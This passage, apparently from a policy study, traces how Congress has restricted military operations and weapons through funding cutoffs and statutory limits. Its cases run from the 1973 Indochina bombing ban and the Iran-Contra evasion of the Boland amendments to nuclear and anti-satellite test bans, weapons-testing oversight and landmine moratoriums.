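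Nixon vetoed the bill on June 27, and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him. But the fiscal year at the time ended on June 30, so much of the government was days from running out of money. The two sides agreed to let the bombing continue for six more weeks, after which a ban would take effect that now also covered North and South Vietnam.

He signed the ban into two spending laws on July 1. Starting August 15, Section 108 of the stopgap funding law barred the use of funds "herein or heretofore appropriated" to pay, directly or indirectly, for combat by American forces "in or over or from off the shores of" the four countries. The ban applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Senate had passed its version 73 to 16. The House approved the final text 266 to 75, and the Senate accepted it by voice vote.

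The bombing stopped on August 15, which is strong evidence that a funding limitation can end an operation a president wants to continue. Nixon had vetoed an earlier version of the cutoff. In November 1972 he had promised South Vietnam's president "swift and severe retaliatory action" if the North broke the coming agreement, and the cutoff took away the means to keep that promise. Watergate had weakened Nixon by then, which helps explain why he compromised, but not why the bombing stopped on the day the cutoff took effect.

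The phrase "herein or heretofore" left a gap because it covered money already appropriated but not money Congress would appropriate later. In October Congress extended the stopgap law and then passed a separate ban, with no end date, on funds "heretofore or hereafter appropriated". A later foreign aid act also prohibited "paramilitary" operations, a restriction that the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007) identifies as new.

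The ban outlasted Nixon's presidency, and American bombers did not return when North Vietnam overran the South in 1975. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress is loath to pull purse strings* describes later accusations that Congress had undermined the war effort. Despite the ban, President Ford sent Marines and aircraft against Cambodian forces in May 1975 to recover the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship they had seized.

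### A finding by the president

In December 1974 Congress also used its control of funding to restrict secret operations. Section 32 of the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1974*, known as the Hughes–Ryan amendment, barred the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from spending money on foreign operations other than intelligence gathering "unless and until the President finds" that each operation is important to national security. The president also had to describe it to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion".

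Until then, a president could let aides run an operation and deny knowing about it if it went wrong. Hughes–Ryan made it illegal to spend any money on an operation unless the president had personally made a finding. But the amendment covered only the CIA, did not require the finding to be in writing, and set no deadline for telling Congress. In 1980 Congress replaced the original reporting rule with a duty to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed".

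### Five versions of the Boland amendment

In December 1981 President Reagan signed a finding that approved CIA support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's leftist Sandinista government. The administration told Congress it wanted to stop arms from reaching guerrillas in El Salvador, but the Contras wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas. Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House intelligence committee, sponsored a series of limits on this support that Congress rewrote almost every year.

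| In force | Agencies covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 to December 1983 | CIA and Defense Department | No money from that act for overthrowing Nicaragua's government or provoking a war between Nicaragua and Honduras |
| December 1983 to October 1984 | Those two and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" | At most $24 million for the fiscal year |
| October 1984 to December 1985 | The same | No money for military support, direct or indirect. From August 1985 the State Department could give $27 million in humanitarian aid. |
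| December 1985 to October 1986 | The same | Only communications equipment, related training, and intelligence information and advice |
| October 1986 to September 1987 | All U.S. personnel, for the ban on entering Nicaragua | $100 million in aid, including military aid, but no U.S. personnel inside Nicaragua to advise, train or supply the rebels |

The first version depended on the word "purpose". Representative Tom Harkin proposed banning all military support for fighting in or against Nicaragua. Boland offered a milder substitute acceptable to the administration, and the House adopted it 411 to 0. Harkin also tried to bar aid to any group known to want the government overthrown, but lost. Administration officials then argued that only the American purpose mattered, whatever the Contras intended, and cited Harkin's defeat as proof. During the debate, Senator Chris Dodd warned that there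 were "any number of ways" around the clause, according to a 1987 White House memorandum in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* files.

The second version covered spending that had the effect of supporting the war, whatever its purpose. In April 1984 the press reported that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors. The agency had reportedly charged the $1.2 million cost of a ship used in the mining to its general budget, where it did not count toward the $24 million limit. Both chambers condemned the mining, and support for the program fell.

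The third version, often called Boland II, became law on October 12, 1984. Boland told the House that "there are no exceptions to the prohibition" and that it covered even salaries and equipment acquired at no cost. The Senate had voted 57 to 42 against a cutoff, but it accepted this one in return for a way to reverse it. After February 1985 the president could report that military aid was necessary, and Congress could then release $14 million by joint resolution. Reagan sent the report in April. The Senate voted 53 to 46 to release the money, but the House voted 248 to 180 against it.

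Boland II had an immediate effect on the CIA, its main target. Headquarters ordered field stations to "cease and desist" from any direct or indirect support for the rebels and to limit contacts with them to collecting intelligence.

### How the White House kept the war going

Reagan had told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul". The job went to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), a White House body that advises the president and coordinates the agencies. One of its officers, Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, ran what he later called a "full-service covert operation".

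According to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987), Reagan and his aides secretly raised $34 million for the Contras from other countries between June 1984 and early 1986, more than the $24 million that Congress had allowed for all of FY1984. Private donors added $2.7 million. North and a retired general, Richard Secord, used a private organization called the Enterprise, which had its own planes, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts. In 1985 the NSC staff began selling missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. In February 1986 Iran paid over $6 million more for 1,000 anti-tank missiles than the Enterprise had paid the U.S. government for them, and North used part of the difference for the Contras.

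Officials later argued that none of this broke the law, because the NSC staff was not an agency "involved in intelligence activities". The only written opinion from the time that supported this view came from Bretton Sciaroni, counsel to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, who had never practiced law before taking that job. He reasoned that the NSC only coordinated other agencies and had no operational role. When he testified in 1987, he agreed that nobody had told him about North's operation and that he had relied on incorrect facts. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the law did cover the NSC staff.

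White House lawyers made a stronger argument in 1987, that the Boland amendments restricted the spending of "funds" and not conduct, so soliciting a king or a millionaire was allowed. Boland II applied to funds "available to" the named agencies, and a Saudi donation to a rebel bank account is hard to describe that way. Senator Ted Stevens, who helped negotiate the clause, had said on the Senate floor that the Contras could live on help from "elsewhere in the world" in the meantime. But he did not suggest that American officials could raise the money, and a State Department official assured Congress that none were doing so because Boland II forbade it.

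North's salary was a problem for both arguments because the Defense Department, which Boland II named, paid it. Sciaroni had warned that this might bring North under the ban, and the national security adviser, John Poindexter, later said, "we were willing to take some risks".

Officials behaved as though they expected to lose the argument in public. In 1985 Poindexter's predecessor, Robert McFarlane, assured three congressional committees that the NSC staff was obeying the letter and spirit of the law. According to the investigating committees' full report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), Poindexter kept Sciaroni's opinion quiet because he feared that Congress would close the loophole if it found out.

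Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of Secord's supply planes on October 5, 1986, and the operation collapsed. On October 18, military aid to the Contras became legal again.

### Findings and prosecutions

The Iran–Contra committees reported in November 1987 that the operation had evaded "the letter and spirit" of the Boland amendment. They also concluded that paying for it with foreign gifts and the proceeds of government missile sales violated the Constitution's rule that only Congress can appropriate money. They could not establish whether Reagan knew that profits from the Iran sales went to the Contras, but held him ultimately responsible. In a dissenting report published by the National Security Archive, a minority of the members found "mistakes in judgment" but "no constitutional crisis", and argued that the Constitution protected many of the central actions.

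The findings rule failed too. No finding covered North's Contra operation, and Reagan said he had not known about it. Reagan signed a finding for a November 1985 missile shipment to Iran only after it had taken place, and Poindexter later destroyed the finding. On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed another finding, for direct sales to Iran, and decided not to tell Congress. Missiles were already on their way to Iran several months later, when CIA Director William Casey promised the Senate intelligence committee advance notice whenever a continuing operation first supplied "significant military equipment" (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

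Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who spent years on prosecutions, concluded in the *Executive Summary* of his final report that the support for the Contras violated the Boland ban, but the ban had no criminal penalty of its own. The officials he convicted had lied to Congress, withheld information from it or destroyed records. A judge allowed a charge of conspiring to defy Congress's controls, but the administration refused to declassify evidence that North needed for his defense, and the charge was dropped. Appeals courts reversed the convictions of North and Poindexter because their televised testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced the trials. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned several other officials.

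### Name every agency, cover every source of money

The two cutoffs differed partly in the cost of what they tried to stop. An air war needs bases, bombers, crews and fuel that only a military budget can pay for, whereas a few rich donors could afford to support the Contras. A ban on spending therefore works best against expensive operations. Stopping a cheap one requires a ban on the activity itself, whoever pays for it.

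When Congress wrote Boland II in 1984, it already had a better model in the 1976 Angola ban, whose text was "no assistance of any kind may be provided", without naming any agency or fund. Boland II used much of the Angola ban's other language but applied it to a list of agencies and the money available to them. Officials could therefore argue about whether the NSC was on the list and whether the money was the NSC's.

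Congress wrote both lessons into the law on covert action in August 1991. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* now requires a written finding, or in an emergency a written record that becomes a finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened. It must name every agency with a significant role and state whether any outside party will pay. A companion section bars spending on covert action without a finding, whether Congress appropriated the money or it is "otherwise available" to any part of the government.

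The president must normally tell the intelligence committees before a covert operation starts, but can delay notice and explain later. The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, so the armed forces can use a new weapon in an ordinary campaign without a presidential finding.

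## Laws that forbid or require weapons tests: satellites and nuclear warheads, 1983–2003

A test of a major weapon usually costs more and is harder to hide than a secret supply flight. It needs a range, instruments, months of preparation and a line in a budget, and a test in space or deep underground also produces debris or tremors that other countries can detect. A military that cannot test a weapon has trouble trusting it or persuading Congress to buy it in quantity. Starting in 1983, Congress restricted and then banned tests of an anti-satellite missile and of nuclear warheads. It also required realistic tests of major weapons before the Pentagon could buy them in bulk. In 1993 it tried to stop a class of warhead at the research stage, and that attempt is the hardest of these four measures to judge.

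### One satellite, September 1985

In the early 1980s the Air Force was developing a missile that an F-15 fighter would carry to high altitude and fire into space. Its warhead, a homing device about the shape of a tin can, would destroy a satellite by crashing into it. The Soviet Union had an older anti-satellite weapon, which it last tested in 1982. The next year it announced that it would stop testing as long as other countries refrained from testing too.

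In 1983 Congress first required a presidential certification before the United States could test weapons against objects in space. In 1984 the House wanted a ban and the Senate did not, so they compromised by banning tests until March 1, 1985, and allowing up to three after that (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The two chambers disagreed again in 1985. In June the House voted 229 to 193 for an amendment by George Brown of California to ban tests against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had resumed its own (Voteview, *99th Congress > House > Vote 178*, 1985). The Senate's version let the president test without limit after certifying that he was trying to negotiate with the Soviets.

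The 1984 compromise still applied that summer, and it too required a certification. President Reagan sent it on August 20, attesting that the United States was "endeavoring in good faith" to negotiate the strictest possible limits on such weapons, consistent with national security (Reagan Library, 1985). Opponents of the test sued, arguing that the certification did not meet the law's requirements. On September 12 Judge Norma Johnson refused to stop the test. Physics Today reported that she considered the issue mainly a political question, found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and saw little evidence of "irreparable harm".

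The missile hit its target the next day. A senior Air Force officer said the satellite, launched in 1979 to last at most three years, had "outlived its usefulness". A week later it emerged that the satellite had been sending back data on the sun until impact.

That was the only intercept. In December 1985 Congress adopted the House's approach in the stopgap spending law for FY1986, *Public Law 99-190* (1985). The law barred spending on tests of the weapon against an object in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested a dedicated anti-satellite weapon that way. Congress renewed the ban in 1986 and 1987.

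In the 1984 law, Congress had accepted the president's word that he was negotiating in good faith. The December clause, like the one on canisters for the binary nerve-gas shell, made the certification depend on something others could check. The condition was a Soviet test, and American radars tracked objects in orbit. The Soviet Union also had a reason to maintain its own halt, since one Soviet test would have freed the United States to resume testing.

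The Air Force still wanted to test the missile, so it kept flying it, aiming at stars to see whether the sensors could find and follow a source of heat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*, such a flight could also test whether the heat of climbing through the atmosphere would disturb the missile's heat-seeking sensors. These flights were legal because the clause covered only tests against objects in space, and stars were not treated as such objects. The flights could not show that the missile would hit a satellite again.

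The Pentagon cancelled the program in 1988. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* attributes the cancellation to arms control politics, cost overruns and technical problems, which are hard to separate. The ban probably made the other two problems worse, because a program that can't be shown to work is easy to cut when money is short. The ban clearly stopped intercepts the Air Force had planned, since the 1984 law had allowed three and only one took place.

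The limit lasted no longer than the missile it was written for. In the early 1990s Congress put a similar ban on a ground-based laser, then let it lapse, and in 1997 the Army fired the laser at an aging Air Force satellite. In February 2008 the Navy destroyed a failing spy satellite with a missile fired from a ship. No law on anti-satellite tests prohibited either action.

### The fifteen tests that never took place

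The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, by its own count. By then, treaties had moved testing underground and limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The last test, code-named "Divider", took place on September 23, 1992, according to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service (2003). Nine days later, President George H. W. Bush signed the law that ended U.S. nuclear testing.

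The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in October 1990 and France in April 1992, and many members of Congress wanted the United States to do the same. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached their amendment to the yearly spending bill for energy and water projects, which also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, a state Bush needed in that November's election. Bush signed the bill, but in his signing statement he objected that the amendment made American testing depend on another country's actions rather than on American security needs, and said he would work for a new law.

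The amendment, section 507 of the act, worked in stages:

- It banned all tests until July 1, 1993.
- From then until September 30, 1996, it allowed at most five tests a year and 15 in total, mostly to check safety features on warheads. The president first had to send Congress a report setting out the planned tests.
- After September 30, 1996, it banned tests entirely "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the ban "is lifted".

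It also required a yearly report on how the president planned to reach a treaty banning all tests by the same 1996 date.

President Clinton inherited the decision on the 15 tests. Thomas Graham, an arms control official at the time, writes in *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) that in February 1993 nobody in the government was arguing for extending the moratorium. He recalls that all the national security agencies supported the five tests a year that the law permitted, and that some officials also favored a treaty that would still allow explosions of up to one kiloton.

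Clinton chose not to test, saying on July 3 that American weapons were safe and reliable and that the benefits of more tests were not worth encouraging other countries to resume theirs. He extended the moratorium then and twice more. The last extension, in January 1995, was to run until a test ban treaty took effect, provided that countries had signed one by the end of September 1996. Clinton had said that if another country tested, he would prepare to test and seek Congress's approval. China tested in October 1993, but the preparations did not lead to an American test, and none followed the French explosions of 1995 and early 1996.

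Section 507 left Clinton legally free to hold all 15 tests, but it changed what happened if a president did nothing. Before 1992, the laboratories tested several times a year unless someone stopped them. Under section 507, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Nikitin 2016), Clinton had to decide whether to ask Congress to resume testing. A new president facing united advice from the agencies could keep testing stopped simply by not asking. The end of the Cold War had also reduced the need for new warheads, so Clinton might have stopped testing without the law, though perhaps not in 1993.

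### A ban that ended in 1998

Section 507 permanently banned American nuclear testing, with an exception if another country tested. India tested in May 1998, less than two years after the permanent ban began. Under the wording of the law, India's first explosion lifted the ban, and no statute has prohibited underground American nuclear tests since. Pakistan tested in response the same month, and North Korea has since tested six times, most recently in 2017.

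How Congress wrote the condition explains this. The choices it made, and rejected, look like this:

| Clause | Foreign act that frees the United States to test | Who decides whether it happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite ban, 1985 | A Soviet anti-satellite test against an object in space | The president, by certification | The Soviet Union never tested, and the ban held until the program ended |
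| House proposal for a one-year nuclear moratorium, 1992 | A nuclear test by any former Soviet republic | The president, by certification | Never became law |
| Section 507, 1992 | A nuclear test by any foreign state after September 30, 1996 | Nobody: the ban lifts by itself | India's test ended the ban |

The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* summarizes the one-year moratorium that Representative Mike Kopetski proposed. His amendment made American restraint depend on whether the countries whose arsenal American warheads were meant to deter also refrained from testing. Under Section 507, a test by any foreign country ended the ban. India's tests therefore ended it, even though they gave the United States no new technical reason to test. The section did not let Congress decide whether a foreign test mattered, and it did not restore the ban once the testing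 stopped.

Congress has had chances to fix this. In 1996 senators debated an amendment by Jon Kyl and Harry Reid that would instead have given the government more freedom to test after the cutoff. The Clinton administration opposed it in a letter read into the debate, which warned of "a genuine risk of delaying or derailing" the treaty talks, and the amendment did not become law. In 2013 Congress rewrote the section but kept the old sentence about foreign tests word for word, as the United States Code's notes show, although three countries had by then met its condition. The section is now in title 10 of the U.S. Code, next to a stricter provision that bars the use of money from any act, in any year, to maintain the ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, with no exception if another country tests.

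### Why no president has tested

Since 1998, the United States has refrained from nuclear testing as a matter of policy. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, and it has still not entered into force. Presidents who disliked the treaty still kept the moratorium on testing. George W. Bush's administration opposed ratification, and in 2007 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told the Senate that the administration could not guarantee the moratorium would continue.

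Money is a large part of the explanation, because the people best placed to demand a test had a well-funded alternative. In 1993 the government began a program called stockpile stewardship, which uses computer models and laboratory experiments to judge whether old warheads still work. Some experiments are "subcritical", meaning they squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, had conducted 34 of these by May 2024. It requested $4.2 billion for its main research account for FY2026, $1.1 billion more than the year before. Since FY2003 the law has also required the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces to assess the warheads every year, and so to say whether the program is working. In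 August 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

A nuclear test would also take time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) lists the official goal as 24 to 36 months from a president's decision to the test, and reports that environmental and safety rules slow the process more than equipment does. A president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

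Many weapons scientists also see strategic reasons not to resume testing. Siegfried Hecker, who once ran the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that the United States has tested far more than Russia or China and has better computers, so a general return to testing would help those countries catch up. Advocates of testing reply that the threat of a test could be useful in negotiations with both countries, or that new weapons need to be proven by testing. Officials in Trump's first administration discussed a test in 2020, and the House voted that summer to bar funding for one, but the provision did not become law.

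### The order of October 2025

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because of other countries' programs. According to ExecutiveGov, he added that the process would begin immediately. The order seemed odd because the Energy Department, not the Department of War, runs nuclear test explosions, and no country except North Korea is known to have held one since 1998. American officials do suspect smaller violations. Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia conducted experiments that released some nuclear energy, and it says it cannot see enough of China's activity to be sure what China has done.

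Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he did not expect explosive tests (McKenzie, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*, 2025). The Kremlin said that Russia had kept to the global ban and would test if the United States did (Madhani, 2025). In December, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what policy, if any, had changed. Wright again stressed non-explosive tests in April 2026 (Defense Daily, *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests*, 2026).

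On September 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) set off ordinary chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts by other countries. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to U.S. accusations that China has secretly conducted decoupled nuclear tests. A decoupled explosion takes place inside a large cavity that muffles the shock, so distant instruments record a smaller event or none. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration was pressing Beijing to let each side visit the other's nuclear sites.

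The United States has therefore gone 34 years, under six presidents, without an explosive nuclear test. Section 507 restricted testing for less than six of those years. It is the best example so far of a temporary law that gave a policy time to become a habit, but relying on that habit is risky. If Trump ordered an explosive test tomorrow, opponents would need a new funding limitation to stop it. Preparing the test would take two or three years, which would give Congress time to pass one.

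Evasion has not been much of a problem. Neither section 507 nor the treaty bans the subcritical experiments that critics abroad sometimes complain about.

### Spratt–Furse and the five-kiloton line

In 1993 Congress tried to stop a type of nuclear weapon at an earlier stage, during research and development. Two analysts at Los Alamos had proposed very small nuclear warheads in 1991 for use against regional enemies, and some members of Congress feared that such warheads would be more likely to be used. Representatives John Spratt of South Carolina and Elizabeth Furse of Oregon put a ban in the NDAA for FY1994. It prohibited the Energy Department from doing research and development "which could lead to the production" of a new warhead with a yield below five kilotons. Some American bombs could be set well below five kilotons, and the ban exempted low-yield weapons already in production. It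 also exempted work on the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and on understanding what other countries might build.

The dispute was over the words "could lead to", because almost any study of a small warhead could eventually lead to one. A strict reading barred physicists from sketching a design, while a looser one allowed paper studies of warheads that nobody meant to build. Officials who wanted to repeal the ban said that scientists avoided whole subjects because they could not tell what it prohibited. Its defenders answered that laboratories could still study the physics, and that a ban on research was meant to stop a project before it gained a budget and political supporters.

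In 2003, at the request of the George W. Bush administration, Congress repealed the ban on research into low-yield nuclear weapons. Under a provision reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, the energy secretary still "may not commence the engineering development phase" of a low-yield weapon without Congress's specific authorization. In that phase, a design becomes a product, with drawings, contracts and a schedule. Outsiders could check compliance with the new limit because spending on engineering development appears in the budget. For FY2005, a Republican-led House subcommittee under David Hobson of Ohio also cut off money for the studies of new warhead concepts that the repeal had made legal.

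It is hard to say whether the original ban changed anything. No new low-yield warhead appeared during its ten years, but the Pentagon was not asking for one for most of that time, and the laboratories could not have tested a new design. The best evidence that the ban mattered is the effort officials put into repealing it. Nobody has shown that the laboratories broke it, but a violation could have been a conversation or a computer file, which seismographs cannot detect as they can a nuclear test.

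The low-yield warhead came later, and it needed no nuclear test because it modified a design that the laboratories had already proved. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed reducing the power of some existing submarine-launched warheads, and Congress approved the money. The Energy Department finished the first one, the W76-2, in early 2019. That year the House voted to block its deployment, but negotiators dropped the clause, and in February 2020 the Pentagon confirmed that the Navy had fielded it. Its yield is secret, but outside analysts put it at about five kilotons. That is almost exactly the old Spratt–Furse limit, so it is unclear whether that law would have covered the warhead.

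Congress has lately instead required the president to keep nuclear weapons. The NDAA now regularly requires at least 400 intercontinental missiles, Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, notes in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*. He complains of a "ratcheting" effect in which nuclear weapons only increase.

### Testing as a duty: the Sergeant York gun

The Congresses that restricted anti-satellite tests also thought the services tested their weapons too little. The Army, Navy and Air Force each ran the trials of their own new weapons and had reasons to want good results. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, over the Pentagon's objections. Operational testing means having ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions against a simulated enemy. The Senate confirms the director, who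 reports to the defense secretary and sends Congress a report every year.

Under a later law, a major program may not go beyond "low-rate initial production", the small early batches, until it has completed operational testing and Congress has received a report from the office's director. The report must say whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable for combat. The law lets the Pentagon buy the weapon even if the findings are unfavorable.

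When the office was starting up, the Army was buying the Sergeant York, a weapon meant to protect tanks from helicopters and other aircraft. It had two 40-millimeter guns and a radar adapted from a fighter jet's, mounted on an old tank chassis. The Army planned to buy 618 and had signed a production contract before development was finished. At a demonstration in 1982, the turret reportedly swung toward the reviewing stand. By 1985, with the gun in production and its faults widely reported, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made its future depend on realistic trials, which the new office monitored. The trials showed little improvement over the weapons the Army already had. Weinberger cancelled the program in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

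A testing requirement can stop a weapon without a majority in Congress being persuaded that it is immoral or dangerous, as a ban would require. The Army wanted the gun, but the trials gave the defense secretary a reason to cancel it. The testing office deserves only part of the credit, since its first director had arrived a few months earlier and the gun already had many opponents. Few weapons are cancelled this way. Operational testing more often sends a program back for repairs or records a defect that the service accepts.

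The Pentagon has also found ways to buy many weapons before they are approved for full-rate production. The F-35 fighter did not get that approval until March 2024, because a required set of simulated combat trials was years late. By then the manufacturer had delivered more than 900 aircraft, all officially under low-rate production. Congress opened another route in 2015, when it created a fast track called the "middle tier of acquisition" for weapons the services want within about five years and exempted programs on it from the definition of a major program.

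### The testing office since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization of the testing office, saying an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office's total budget request for FY2025 was about $350 million, and salaries for a few dozen people are a small fraction of that, so most of the saving would have had to come from test support and contractors.

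At Congress's request, GAO reviewed the cuts. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, concluded that they had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, measured against authorized positions, the civilian staff fell from 126 to 30. The remaining officials took on more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

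The list of programs the office oversees also shrank. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office wrote in an October 2025 letter that the Pentagon had reported 251 programs on the list on August 5, and that the testing office removed 94 of them from its website two days later. GAO puts the number removed at 90, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The letter also cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the office adding Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project, to its list. The Pentagon said the reason was efficiency, and Warren complains that it would not release the review behind the decision.

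Fast-track programs get the least attention. In FY2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of them, but in February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 fast-track programs.

In August 2026 the office's public reports disappeared from its website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested that public findings are a key part of the office's job, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure" for operational security. POGO, a watchdog group that has posted its own copies, found that on August 17 the files were still on the Pentagon's server and only the links had been removed.

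None of this required a change in the law. The director still exists, and a major program still needs a report before full-rate production. Congress required the report by statute but left the defense secretary wide control over how many people work in the office that writes it. That matters for any new duty, including the Senate's 2026 plan to have the office test autonomous weapons. A report from an overloaded official working outside their field satisfies the statute and lets a program proceed, just as a report from an expert with time to watch the trials does.

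## Landmines and cluster munitions, 1992 to the present

Congress can restrict a weapon through testing laws before troops receive it, but it has rarely tried to limit one they already have. It did so in the 1990s with anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Because no operator chooses a landmine's target, landmines are a crude precursor to autonomous weapons, although Directive 3000.09 exempts mines.

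A 1992 law stopped exports of anti-personnel mines, and Congress renewed it for many years. A 1996 law required American forces to stop using the mines for one year, starting in February 1999, but Congress repealed it four months before then.

### The export moratorium

Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, wrote the landmine export moratorium, which became section 1365 of the NDAA for FY1993. It took effect when President George H. W. Bush signed the act on October 23, 1992, and was to last a year. Leahy's Senate web page, *Landmines & Cluster Munitions*, describes it as the first law by any government to ban landmine exports.

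A 1993 Senate bill to extend the moratorium, *S. 1276*, shows how such a ban worked. It barred sales, transfers, export licenses and foreign aid that would supply landmines. Because it listed the banned transactions, officials could not argue about which office or whose money it covered, as they had over Boland II. It did not apply to Claymores, which soldiers usually set off by hand.

The Senate voted 100 to 0 for a longer moratorium in 1993, and Congress put a three-year extension into the next NDAA. It put later extensions into other bills, including the omnibus spending law for FY2000. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, part of a yearly survey by campaigners against both weapons, describes an unbroken ban on exports since October 1992.

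The United States had exported more than 5.6 million anti-personnel mines before 1992, but little of that trade remained for the moratorium to stop. According to *Landmines*, an August 1998 report by the Congressional Research Service, the State Department had approved only ten commercial export licenses in the previous decade, worth $980,000 in all. That figure omits government-to-government sales, but American companies were clearly not losing much. A market research firm predicted that foreign manufacturers would meet the demand. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the moratorium had not changed how anyone used mines in war.

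The moratorium had more influence on other governments. By the summer of 1993 the European Parliament had called for a five-year moratorium, according to the findings in a House bill, *H.R. 2706*. That December the United Nations General Assembly, at American urging, asked all countries to stop exporting the mines, and dozens announced moratoriums over the next few years. France went further in September 1995, promising also to end production and start destroying its stocks, according to a news report that Leahy reprinted in the Congressional Record.

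Campaigners had been pressing these governments since 1991, so some would probably have acted anyway. But Leahy's law came first and let American diplomats ask other countries to do what the United States had already done. When Clinton (1996) announced that the United States would seek a worldwide ban on using the mines, he named the export moratorium as one of the foundations of that effort.

That October Canada began talks on a treaty to ban the mines completely. Countries began signing it in Ottawa in December 1997, and some 125 had signed by the following summer. The United States joined the negotiations but refused to sign. Clinton wanted an exception for the border between North and South Korea, and the military wanted to keep mixing anti-personnel mines into its anti-tank minefields.

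### A halt on use that never began

Leahy also proposed halting the use of anti-personnel mines, and the Senate passed his proposal 67 to 27 in 1995. It became section 580 of the foreign aid appropriations act that Clinton signed on February 12, 1996. The section barred American forces from using the mines for one year, starting February 12, 1999. Soldiers could still use command-detonated Claymores, and could lay mines along recognized international borders and in demilitarized zones if they marked and monitored the minefields to protect civilians.

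Those exceptions seem designed for Korea, where a demilitarized zone separates North and South. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected. Seoul is about 30 miles south of the zone, and commanders also expected to use mines to slow an army that had already crossed. Aircraft and artillery would scatter these mines in the enemy's path, and troops cannot fence and monitor such a minefield during an invasion.

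The halt would also have taken away some anti-tank weapons. Three of the military's main scatterable systems mixed anti-tank mines with anti-personnel mines, which kept enemy soldiers from clearing a path. Commanders could not fire one type without the other. The Congressional Research Service report includes an Army officer's estimate that the law would have eliminated two-thirds of the military's scatterable anti-tank capability, including every system delivered by aircraft.

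Opponents in Congress acted first, in 1997, when the House National Security Committee backed a clause requiring the defense secretary to certify that any ban on using the mines would not harm combat capability. That September the trade newspaper Defense Week reported that the Joint Chiefs had warned that casualties could rise by a third without mines. In May 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Hugh Shelton, asked the Senate Armed Services Committee for relief. They wrote that no technical alternative was likely before 2003, and that defending Korea alone would take about 17,000 more troops without the mines.

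Fifteen retired commanders disagreed in an open letter to Clinton in April 1996, calling a ban humane and militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. But few members of Congress wanted to overrule the serving officers who were responsible for war plans.

Congress repealed section 580 in the NDAA for FY1999. Clinton signed the act on October 17, 1998, and welcomed "the legislative relief that I had requested" (*Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, 1998). According to an Army text, *Law of War*, the result was that "no moratorium will take place."

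Besides the landmine halt, *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) found no case of Congress restricting a president's use of an existing weapon. The 1998 law that made using chemical weapons a crime is arguably one, since the Army still had thousands of tons of them, but the United States had already promised by treaty never to use them. Because the landmine halt never took effect, no president had to choose between obeying it and claiming it was unconstitutional.

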